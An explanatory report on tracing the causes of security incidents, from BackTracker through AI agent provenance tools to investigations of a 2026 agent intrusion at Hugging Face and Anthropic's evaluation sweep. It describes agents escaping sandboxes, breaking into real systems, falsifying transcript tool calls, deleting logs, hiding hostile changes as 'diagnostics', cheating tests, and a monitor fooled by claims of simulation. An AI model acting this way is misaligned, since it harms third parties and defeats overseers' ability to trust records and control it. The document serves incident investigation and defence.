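BackTracker's designers tested it on a honeypot, a computer they left vulnerable so that intruders would attack it. They traced three real attacks and a fourth they staged while the machine was busy serving web pages and compiling software.

| Detection point | Events in the log | Events in the graph | Events after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered login program | 1,204,166 | 9,825 | 28 |
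| Suspicious process, from the same log | 1,204,166 | 2,635 | 25 |
| Program scanning other machines | 382,955 | 2,414 | 41 |
| Altered settings file (staged attack) | 55,894,869 | 3,387 | 81 |

In every case the final graph showed how the intruder had got in. The first two attacks were mixed together in one day's log, and choosing a different detection point separated them. The first graph also included the actions of one of the researchers, who had noticed a strange file the intruder had left behind and run it out of curiosity. Running it altered the login program.

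Reading the log backward removed more than 99% of the events, but nearly 10,000 remained in the first case, too many for a person to examine, so BackTracker also used filters. One hid files that processes had read but nobody had changed during the period. Hiding these can't break a causal chain within that period. Another ignored a few files that almost every session reads and writes, such as the list of logged-in users. This is riskier because an intruder might have used one of them in the attack. The designers therefore expected administrators to run the program several times with different filters.

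Logging added almost no overhead on the lightly used honeypot. In the staged attack, it slowed the machine by 9% and produced 1.2 gigabytes a day, and building the graph took just under three hours. The test covered only four attacks, all entering through the same web server software, but it showed that the method was practical.

BackTracker can't follow a causal link that isn't logged, and this limitation matters for agents. If an intruder steals a password and later logs in with it, BackTracker can trace the damage back to that login but can't connect the login to the theft, because no log covers what the intruder remembers.

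### Dependency explosion

The rule that a process depends on everything it read earlier works well for programs that run briefly. A program that runs all day reads from hundreds of sources, so each thing it writes seems to depend on all of them. Researchers call this dependency explosion.

*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, gives an example from 29 minutes of ordinary computer use. A user clicked a link in a phishing email, and the browser downloaded a malicious program. Tracing back from that program led to the browser, which had 225 network connections, only one of them malicious. Timing would not have identified the malicious one, because the connection closest in time to the download was to Google, and the browser had used 21 harmless connections between contacting the malicious site and saving the file.

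Lee and colleagues addressed this by dividing each process into smaller units. Most long-running programs repeat a loop, handling one request or one email on each pass, so they treated each pass as a separate object and logged when one pass handed work to another. All 94 long-running programs they examined had such a loop. In the phishing example, the graph shrank from 354 links to 23 and still led to the right email. Graph size alone is a poor measure of success, because an earlier method, which divided processes at each new network read, cut the graph to 145 links but lost the connection to the email.

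Dividing programs this way requires changing them, which is often impossible with commercial software, as Hassan, Guo and colleagues point out in *NODOZE*. They instead ranked events by how rarely each had happened before in the same organisation. In one exercise, a receptionist's computer raised two similar alerts about unusual connections to other machines. One came from malware, and the other from a diagnostic tool that technical support had run. The alerts could be told apart by their histories, because only the malware's was full of rare events.

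Hassan and colleagues estimated that their ranking would remove 84% of the false alarms in a set of 364 alerts, 50 of which came from simulated attacks or malware. That would leave about 50 false alarms alongside the 50 real alerts. On a day with 100 alerts and only one attack, as in the receptionist example, the same reduction would leave about 16 of the 99 false alarms alongside the one real alert.

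Investigators can also use rarity to decide what to examine first when time is short. In *Towards a Timely Causality Analysis for Enterprise Security*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues built a tracer that follows the most unusual events first and stops at a deadline. In their tests on 2.5 billion events from 150 machines, it cut analysis time by up to a factor of 100. Both systems will rank an attack low if its steps look routine.

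The third remedy is to prune the log by deleting entries that seem redundant. Inam and colleagues compared eight pruning techniques and found that the most aggressive removed 87.3% of the log, while all eight together removed only 90.7% because they tended to delete the same entries. Aggressive pruning also tended to make unusual activity harder to detect. Ordinary compression made logs about 23 times smaller without losing anything, and combining it with pruning made them 185 times smaller. A company should probably try compression first, because an investigator can't recover a deleted entry the way they can undo a filter on a graph.

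These remedies have not eliminated the problem. *ProGQL* (2025), which describes a system for querying these graphs, reports that the graphs still often exceed a million links.

### An agent's context as a long-running process

Dependency explosion is extreme in AI agents. Before each action, an agent's model receives text called the context, which *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines as everything the agent has received, produced and reasoned so far. By BackTracker's rule, each action then depends on every earlier one. A run of 300 tool calls has 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 possible links between calls.

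Dividing the run into smaller units helps much less than it did with the browser. A browser can handle one request mostly independently of the others, but an agent's model receives the earlier steps again each time it chooses an action, so a web page the agent read at step 4 could have influenced its command at step 290.

An operating system's log can't narrow the possibilities much either. It may show that the agent's software downloaded a page and later ran a command, but not whether a sentence on the page led to the command. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for keeping evidence about groups of agents, calls this a mismatch of abstraction, because agents influence one another through natural language and the operating system records no link for that influence. More detailed system logs would have the same gap. The problem resembles the stolen password case, except that investigators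 can record most of what passes through an agent's memory.

They need the right records to do so. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends storing the inputs and outputs of every component of an agent, including filters and the code that interprets the model's output, as well as the model's complete inputs. The complete inputs can also rule out a direct influence. Agents often shorten their context on long tasks, so the page from step 4 may have been gone by step 290. If so, it could have influenced the command only through something that remained, such as a summary or a saved note, which the investigator can search for.

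One way to build a more selective graph is to follow the values that an agent passes to its tools. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records which earlier tool calls, or which part of the user's request, supplied each value. Suppose an agent opens a link from a stranger's message, finds an email address on the page, and sends a file to that address. Tracing the address back leads to the page and then to the message. Agent-Sentry treats two or more untrusted sources in a row as a sign that a planted instruction reached the agent indirectly. It also treats a value of unknown origin as hostile, which is sensible because the missing line in the login example made the activity look routine.

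Values are only part of the story, because something an agent reads can change which action it takes without supplying any of the action's contents. Cai, Wen and colleagues distinguish three ways for outside material to reach a sensitive action:

- its content reappears, perhaps reworded, as when an agent puts details from a confidential patient note into a memo;
- it changes the agent's decision, as when a search result tells the agent to send its data to an outside address before running any code;
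- the agent stores it and uses it later, as when a financial forecast saved on one day appears in a report three days afterwards.

Their auditing tool, NeuroTaint, checks finished transcripts for all three. For reworded content, it compares meanings as well as words. For stored material, it keeps a record of origin with each memory. For a changed decision, it runs a counterfactual test, replacing the suspected source with neutral text and checking whether the agent decides differently.

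On 400 test scenarios, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the true connections, and 92.1% of the connections it reported were true. The researchers designed both the tool and the scenarios around the same three categories, so the results may be worse on incidents that fit none of them. The 92.1% figure would also fall where true connections are rarer than in the test, just as most alarms are false because the events they are meant to detect are rare.

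### Testing whether something was the cause

A counterfactual test is the closest an investigator can come to establishing cause, but one rerun isn't enough, because a model can respond differently to the same text. Suppose an agent sends its data to the outside address in 18 of 20 reruns that include the suspicious search result, but in only one of 20 that replace it. The search result very probably caused the agent to send the data. If the agent still sent the data in 17 of the 20 reruns that replaced the result, the investigator should look for another cause.

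Even the second result might not clear the search result completely. If two pages contained the same instruction, and either was enough to persuade the agent, removing only one would change nothing. *HANSARD* describes a measure that allows for this. The degree of responsibility of a possible cause is

1 / (1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other things the investigator must change before removing that cause alters the outcome. A single decisive page has k = 0 and a responsibility of 1. With two pages that are each sufficient, the investigator must remove one before the other becomes decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. With five such pages, each has 1/5.

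This matters when many agents share messages, because an agent may have read the same suggestion several times. To use the measure, an investigator must already know how the causes fit together, which is usually what they are trying to find out. *HANSARD* adds that in one study with human participants, no formal measure consistently matched people's judgements of responsibility. The fractions are still a useful reminder to remove suspected causes together as well as one at a time.

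Some agents are easier to trace because ordinary program code determines the order of their steps. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) studied attacks on five such applications. In one, a research assistant wrote a report with false information about a single topic. The transcript ruled out a model error and a doctored web page, leaving a poisoned document in the assistant's own collection as the remaining explanation. But the log did not record which function call had loaded the document. The code contained 1,895 candidate calls, and the transcript narrowed them only to 1,518, which would have taken hours to check by hand.

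Their tool, Origin, groups the program's variables by the kind of source they deal with, such as web pages or stored documents, so an analyst can search only the relevant group. It helped an analyst find the correct entry point in all eight incidents. If the log includes what the program passed to that function, the analyst can tell the user which document to delete. Otherwise, the analyst can tell the developers where to add logging. However, Cai, Kim and Liu exclude agents whose model chooses the next step, and most of the agents in the 2026 incidents work this way.

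### The chain of thought as evidence of cause

When there are thousands of possible links, the agent's reasoning is often the quickest guide to the right one. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* notes that an agent's intentions often appear in its reasoning before any action reflects them. If an agent writes that it will try the login from a note on the server, the investigator can go straight to that note instead of testing everything the agent had read. BackTracker could not use this kind of evidence because the programs it followed left no record of reasoning.

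But the agent's statement is still a claim about a cause. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, sorts the links in an agent's history by where they came from. The software around the agent records some links directly, such as the fact that the agent opened a document. A person or a model infers others afterwards, for instance by rerunning the agent without the document. The agent declares the rest, and these are the weakest because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

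A model generates its written reasoning just as it generates its answer, and the reasoning may not describe the computation that produced either. Wang and colleagues therefore want investigators to label causal links based on this reasoning as declared, and to check them by replaying the run or by other means. For example, an agent may say it deleted files because of a note that it saw only after the deletion, and investigators could detect this from the timestamps in the log.

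An investigator also can't rule out a cause just because the agent's reasoning doesn't mention it. UK AISI found that models often cheated without writing any reasoning about it, so testing only the causes an agent mentioned would miss some real ones. It would also be a mistake to stop at the first cause the agent mentions, as an auditor might have stopped at Sullivan's account of prepaid capacity.

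Time order has a similar limitation. It can rule out an event that happened too late to be the cause, but it can't show that an earlier event was responsible. In the graphs that Wang and colleagues propose, one step following another doesn't count as a link. If a log shows an agent opening a document and then deleting a file, it establishes only that the document could have influenced the deletion. BackTracker's rule likewise identifies only possible causes.

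### Forward tracing

After finding the cause, an investigator needs to find everything else it affected. Forward tracing reads the same log from the cause onward. It adds an object to the graph if something already there affected it after that earlier item's time limit. In the login example, starting from the outside address at 10:00 adds the web server, the shell, "helper", P and the login program. The scheduler no longer appears, because it affected P but nothing in the chain affected it. If the log continued, the graph would also include anyone who used the altered login program after 10:09, and those people may need to change their passwords.

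In *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, King, Mao and colleagues extended BackTracker to trace forward and to follow messages between machines. They released a computer worm on a test network of four web servers, where it infected server A from outside and then spread to B, C and D. Only D raised an alert. The system traced the attack back from D to A and then forward from A to B and C, so one alert was enough to find all four infected machines among 1.6 million events.

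Forward graphs tend to grow faster than backward ones because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a process has only one parent but can have many children. A change to a shared file can spread even further. If an intruder alters the password file, every user who later logs in will appear to be affected, as will every file those users change.

Agents that share notes can produce the same kind of growth. If five agents read a harmful suggestion from another agent, and each leaves a note that five more read, the suggestion may have influenced 155 agents after three rounds. Some will have ignored it, so the investigator can start with the agents that acted on it, such as those that tried the same login. Tracing the suggestion this way requires knowing who wrote and who read each note. Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had to trace messages to their authors to follow how the agents' methods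 spread.

King and colleagues kept their forward graphs manageable in a similar way. A worm usually repeats the same actions on each machine, so they used the pattern they had learned while tracing backward to decide which messages to follow forward. An investigator can also use such a pattern without a graph, by searching every transcript for the same outside address, stolen login or distinctive phrase. This look-back sweep can find affected runs even where a missing log line has broken the chain between them.

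## Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion from logs

Two teams reconstructed the July intrusion from different evidence. Hugging Face worked from the traces that agents had left on its servers and on an outside machine they used as a base. The traces showed in detail what the agents had done, but Hugging Face had to guess why. METR, together with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked from the agents' transcripts, which included their reasoning, but first had to establish that it had the right transcripts and could believe them.

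### How Hugging Face noticed

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), the company uses an AI model to separate real signals from noise in its security alerts. It recognised the attack because several of those signals fitted together.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises a more detailed account that Hugging Face released on July 27. Several layers of security software raised signals during the attack, but the company didn't raise the severity of the alerts as it should have, so it didn't connect the signals while the attack was under way. The first confirmed break-in was early on a Saturday. The agents' last recorded action was about 58 hours later, on Monday, after the security team had cut their network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within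 minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

The detection lag of two and a half days was short compared with the median of 14 days that Mandiant reports for intrusions. But by OpenAI's account, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level control of several server clusters in less than 13 hours.

### Recovering 17,600 actions

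Some of the best evidence came from a machine that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. The agents had taken over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and ran much of the attack from there. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from that machine. According to the company's summary, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, staff matched the commands in those logs with Hugging Face's own server records and recovered about 17,600 actions. They grouped these into about 6,280 clusters, with fewer than three actions per cluster on average.

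| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Escaping OpenAI's test environment and setting up the outside base |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

The first two days account for 28% of the actions. Hugging Face's own logs probably contained few of these, because the agents were still working mainly on other companies' systems. Without the outside machine, Hugging Face's timeline would have begun close to the break-in.

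The agents had also scrambled much of the data they moved, so a plain text search of the logs couldn't match it. According to noze, such a search found only 25% of the stolen secrets, and staff found the rest after they worked out how to unscramble the data. If Hugging Face had relied on the plain search to decide which credentials to revoke, it could have left three-quarters of the stolen ones working.

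Hugging Face could answer some questions using records that the agents had not written. It compared its published software with the expected hashes to check that nobody had altered it, and used records of network traffic to rule out bulk copying from an internal database.

An AI model did much of the analysis, including the unscrambling. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes the company's view that AI attackers increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". Agents try more approaches than people do and replace failed ones faster, and each attempt adds to the log.

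### Why commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face first gave the logs to leading commercial models, which noze identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests. Analysing an attack means sending the model large amounts of real attack code, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

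METR ran into similar safeguards when it used an OpenAI model to study the transcripts. OpenAI gave it access without the safeguards, which METR calls crucial to its work. Hugging Face had nobody to ask for such access during the intrusion, and it didn't yet know whose agents had attacked it.

Hugging Face doesn't argue that providers should remove these safeguards, which also hinder attackers. Providers could approve investigators in advance, but approval might not cover every model or every kind of request. A company would therefore be wise to choose a fallback model before it needs one and test it on old attack logs, as noze recommends.

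### What the commands could not show

The figure of 17,600 counts only the actions that Hugging Face recovered. The company got only some of the logs from the outside machine and deciphered most of the scrambled data. Nobody has published an estimate of how many actions are missing.

The commands were also a poor guide to who was attacking. Hugging Face's summary refers to the attacker as "the agent", but METR counted roughly 700 agents that took part. Many of them worked through the same outside machine, which would have made them hard to tell apart.

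Hugging Face's account of the motive was incomplete too. The company inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. This was reasonable, because the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to contain material from ExploitGym and a similar test. But the agents already had a way to produce the answers. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the inquiry, writes that they had developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours.

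They avoided using it because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not solved the task in the intended way. Many attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked. METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since other agents' records might also have shown how the scorer behaved.

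METR understands that no such scorer existed and that the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had. Investigators could not have learned from a log of the agents' commands that they were acting on a mistaken belief, but prevention depends on knowing this. A company should guard its answer keys more closely if agents are after solutions, but if they are trying to satisfy an imaginary scorer, it might do more good to remove the impossible tasks and tell the agents how scoring works.

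### Six days at OpenAI

The METR and Redwood inquiry began at the end of July as a two-day visit to OpenAI's offices and grew to three visits totaling six days. Its three investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They studied 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, using roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, or about $300 per transcript. A company can afford that for one serious incident, but not for an archive of hundreds of millions of transcripts.

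OpenAI had considerable control over the inquiry. It set the dates to examine, supplied all the data and could remove non-public information from the report. It also limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its judgement calls.

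The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and says its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it ruled out counterfactual tests. METR could study the reasons the agents gave in writing, but couldn't test whether those reasons had caused their actions.

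The message board was also difficult to read. OpenAI copied about 20 million files and folders from the part of the Artifactory server that held the main board. About 1.2 million had names beginning with the two letters agents used to mark their messages. More than a million of those were fragments of some 5,900 files, and METR could decode about 4,500 of these files. That left about 63,000 ordinary messages, many of them hard to understand without knowing what the agent that wrote them had been doing.

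The other 18.8 million entries did not look like deliberate messages, but METR estimates from a sample that over 90% of them were also related to cheating. Anyone who had read ten random entries when OpenAI made the copy on July 20 would almost certainly have seen that something was wrong.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

METR began with about 80 transcripts and had about 285 by the end of its first visit. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of the outside machine or of Hugging Face's internal systems. This kind of search quickly finds the main culprits, but it only finds agents that did something investigators knew to look for.

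To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the Hugging Face attack, and METR found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI searched more carefully and found the agents behind six. It then did the same with 2,000 random messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and traced a quarter of those to the transcripts that METR had. Allowing for matches that the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the true share was roughly 30%.

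METR had asked for broader data on August 3 but went ahead without it because OpenAI said assembling everything would take substantial time. After the 30% result, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI selected these with a plain text search for the message board's address in ExploitGym runs from July 7 to 13 by the two models involved. Outsiders can easily judge this selection rule, which doesn't depend on knowing what an agent did after it found the board.

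The larger set changed some of METR's conclusions. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of one of the most important agents. METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators also learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, METR would have reported neither finding.

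### Testing whether the record was complete

METR then repeated the test with the larger set. It drew 100 random messages from July 7 to 13, excluding file fragments, and had an AI model search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. The model found the exact action for 93. For six more, it found the agent but not the action, and for one it found neither.

The agents in the set wrote about 99% of the messages, so few active participants were missing. But the transcripts show only about 93% of the messages being written, so some of those agents' activity is missing from them. With a sample of 100, the first figure could be as low as about 95%, and the second could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. METR puts the two figures at "well over 95%" and "a bit over 90%".

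The test provides little evidence about agents that posted rarely or never. An agent that posted once had only about a 0.16% chance of appearing in a sample of 100 from 63,000 messages, and one that only read the board could not appear. The text search should have caught most agents of both kinds, but this test can't confirm that.

It also cannot measure communication in other places. Agents had used a different part of Artifactory as a message board about five hours before the main one began. They also exchanged files through an outside service and through Hugging Face itself. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on Artifactory. This estimate seemed right to METR, which did not check it carefully. METR's searches of the transcripts suggest that the channels outside Artifactory also carried only a small share.

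Despite these limits, the test takes little effort, and other investigators could use it if they have two records of the same activity. Here, those were a server's list of messages and the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. An investigator who has only transcripts can't tell how many are missing.

### Lost activity and missing times

Most of the transcripts had small gaps. Some ended too early, and others were missing activity because an agent's container (the isolated environment in which its commands ran) had crashed and reverted to an earlier state. A reset erased the latest part of the transcript and of the agent's own memory, but not the messages it had posted. One agent later found messages on the board that it had written but didn't remember sending. METR estimates that resets erased 3–4% of what these agents did after finding the board.

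Many agents stopped at once, at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. All eleven agents that METR's AI analysts ranked as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that day. METR thinks something outside the agents ended their runs, but doesn't know what. OpenAI's infrastructure records might show the cause, but METR could not search them itself.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, giving only an approximate start and end, often days apart. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the rest with the time and computing power available. So the investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to learn the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and assumed the actions in between were evenly spaced. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again at 10:30, with 60 steps between, METR would date the twentieth step to 10:10. That would be wrong if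 one command had taken 25 of those minutes.

METR tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster together and the estimates are least reliable where known times are sparse. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates for them were correct to within a few minutes.

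Errors of that size don't affect most of the story, but they can change which agent appears to have done something first. By METR's estimates, at least three agents had falsified a tool call before the agent that made the idea popular. They may have discovered it independently, or the estimated times may be wrong.

Even exact times can mislead if they come from different kinds of record. OpenAI dates the start of the new message board to 16:01 UTC on July 8, while METR dates it to about 23:00. The transcripts suggest that the times differ because the agent that founded the board spent about seven hours making test entries before it thought of using them to ask other agents for help. OpenAI's time is probably that of the first test entry, which the server recorded. Only the agent's reasoning shows when it began using the entries as messages.

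The timelines also disagree, for less obvious reasons, about when agents took over the Modal customer's application. noze reports that, in Hugging Face's timeline, agents had full control from 04:01 UTC on July 9. In OpenAI's timeline, they first ran code there at 08:30 and gained full control at 11:34. OpenAI's records may have missed the earliest activity. If so, the agents broke in at Modal more than four hours earlier than OpenAI's timeline indicates, and OpenAI's monitors would have had less time to prevent it.

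### Transcripts with false tool calls

In at least 96 of METR's transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified some of the recorded tool calls. Some transcripts showed an output that the command had not produced, and others showed a different command from the one the agent had run. One agent appeared to run a command that should have returned the word "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small tests like this and were obvious once someone looked.

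The AI search that found the 96 transcripts probably missed other cases, since it missed several that METR knew about, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. A more ambitious falsification might not be visible in a transcript. METR thinks such hidden falsification is unlikely, because it would expect to see some attempts between crude tests and perfect concealment, and it found none. This argument is good for July 7 to 13, for which METR had most of the record. It is weaker for the following week, when agents gained much more control over OpenAI's systems, because METR had no transcripts from that week.

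The agents tried to deceive the imaginary scorer, not people. At least 20% of them showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and looser criteria gave estimates around 50%. But they didn't try to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. They often wrote down what they were about to fake and, afterward, whether it had worked.

An agent's reasoning is usually weaker evidence than the record of its actions, but in this case the reasoning was often less misleading and helped expose the false actions. Investigators can't count on this, because an agent that wanted to deceive them would also have a motive to keep its plans out of its reasoning.

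OpenAI's technical report says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate these records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but METR found false outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had provided. Both could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read some other record, or if OpenAI had not observed the cases that METR found. But the monitors that OpenAI ran over old runs after the incident examined actions as well as reasoning. If they read the same kind of transcript as METR, some of what they read was probably false.

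OpenAI could settle the matter by checking what its monitors received for each falsified call in the 96 transcripts. It could also compare the calls with a record that the agents couldn't reach, such as a log kept by the machine that hosted their containers. That comparison might reveal subtler falsifications, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing something odd in the transcript.

The agents had less success in altering the records of their earlier actions. Some deleted log files inside their own containers, but this didn't affect the transcripts METR read, which a separate system recorded. Several agents realised that these files probably weren't the ones reviewers would read, and at least one deleted them anyway in case it helped. Others hoped to trigger a container reset, which would have erased recent activity. METR found no sign that any of them managed it, but a successful reset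 could have erased the evidence of what caused it, so METR's assessment relies partly on the agents' long history of failed attempts.

### Hostile changes labelled "diagnostics"

The agents gave some of their actions innocent-sounding descriptions. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to a private Hugging Face code repository. It titled the proposal "Draft: CI diagnostics" (CI, or continuous integration, is the automatic testing of new code) and added a note asking people not to merge it. Another agent described a malicious settings file as a "standalone metadata test".

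A label like this can work as a cover explanation because engineers often run diagnostics. It may also be partly true. According to OpenAI, opening the proposal caused Hugging Face's system to run code that sent out a network signal, which is a kind of test. But the agent had no right to run it. The note asking people not to merge the change offered no protection, since the code ran without a merge. A reviewer could have exposed the problem by asking who had opened the proposal and whether that person knew about it.

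These were among the strongest examples METR found of agents misleading people. METR concluded that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but seldom about deceiving humans.

METR's AI analysts also handled the labels poorly. The analyst that wrote up the "diagnostics" proposal did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first may have *overstated* the problem, since the agent had approval from the message board. That approval came from other agents that were breaking the rules.

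### Doubts about the AI analysts

METR could not have covered this much material in six days without AI, as the transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens each. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to search them for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. For each section of a transcript, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports on their findings.

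The analysts made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When METR searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, the model returned ten examples, of which only three to six were real. The investigators could check these ten by hand, but they couldn't do that for every search.

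They also had trouble keeping up with the analysts' reports, which ran to well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Although using AI had reduced the time they spent reading transcripts, they barely had time to read the results of two of the twelve searches, on large joint projects and on how the agents organised themselves into teams. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

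METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, as the second analyst did when it treated the board's approval as a real authorisation. A reader who spends a long time reading someone else's reasoning may start to accept its assumptions. This error is worse than a random one because it consistently makes the agents' behaviour look more innocent, so averaging over many transcripts won't remove it.

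GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used to analyze the logs, also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. METR could not rule out that the model lied in some of its analysis, or that reading about agents working together made it more inclined to side with them. The investigators noticed no lies but aren't confident they would have. This uncertainty matters most for the finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people, because METR relied on the model to detect such attempts.

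Hugging Face avoided this conflict by using a model from an unrelated developer. OpenAI might not want to send its agents' private reasoning to a competitor, but investigators could run a model with downloadable weights on OpenAI's own machines. They could give both models the same transcripts and read the ones on which the models disagreed. This would miss errors that both models share, such as a tendency to accept an agent's stated reasons.

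Investigators could catch some of those errors with synthetic cases, like the ones companies use to test their monitors. Before an analyst starts, the investigators could add 50 transcripts in which an agent does something deceptive under an innocent label, then count how many the analyst reports as deceptive. If it reports only 20, they would know to distrust a conclusion that deception was rare.

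## Anthropic's search of its past evaluations

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic had no suspicious event of its own to trace, but on July 23 it started a look-back sweep of its cybersecurity evaluations to see whether its model, Claude, had done anything similar. That same day, staff found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day, it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

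### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. The three incidents came from six of those runs, and Anthropic found a fourth in August. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models, had built the environments.

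| Model | Runs | How it strayed from the exercise | What it did to real systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | Copied credentials and user data, and deleted a user's record |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Learned that its fictional target would install a software package that didn't exist yet | Published a malicious package under that name, which 15 real systems installed, then used one security firm's leaked credentials to enter its database |
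| Internal research model | 1 | Lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 (found in August) | 1 | Accidentally cut off its own target, then couldn't abort the task | Took administrator control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information |

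The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic found the malicious package much sooner. Mythos 5 had published it on PyPI, the main public registry of Python software. *Edition 14* of a journalist's newsletter (Hakan, 2026) dates the upload to July 18, six days before Anthropic identified it. PyPI's security systems had removed the package within an hour, but apparently no one traced it to Anthropic as a result.

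On July 27, Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations. The two it could reach had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could not have relied on them to report the incidents. The company calls its review proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained, but it could have run the same search at any time since April and did so only after a competitor's disclosure.

Routine random sampling would probably not have found these runs either. A 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have been about 1,410 transcripts, with about a 6% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to read about 39% of the runs, or 55,000 transcripts. The sweep could find them in two days because it looked for one kind of event.

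### Why the runs had raised no alarm

Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular both thought this was true, but a misunderstanding between them had left Claude with internet access. The false statement gave Claude a reason to attack real systems, and a reviewer who also believed it would have seen a break-in at a real company as progress on the exercise.

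Few people could question that explanation, since Anthropic reviewed only a sample of most evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards. It had also turned off the filters that normally stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks, to measure what the model could do. Leaving the filters on would have blocked the attacks, but they would have been useless for alerting staff to the incidents. When Anthropic later ran them on the transcripts of the first three incidents, they triggered almost at once, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Even when given only the agents' actions, the filters flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the agent reached the internet.

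Anthropic also tested its offline monitor on the three incidents. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack, but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as justifying the attack. When staff removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions.

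That difference would have mattered more if Anthropic had sampled the actions. The Mythos 5 run had about 1,880 actions, of which the monitor would flag roughly 19 with the chain of thought and 940 without it. If Anthropic had sampled each action independently at 0.2%, its rate for this kind of traffic, the chance of drawing at least one flagged action would have been about 4% with the chain of thought and about 85% without it.

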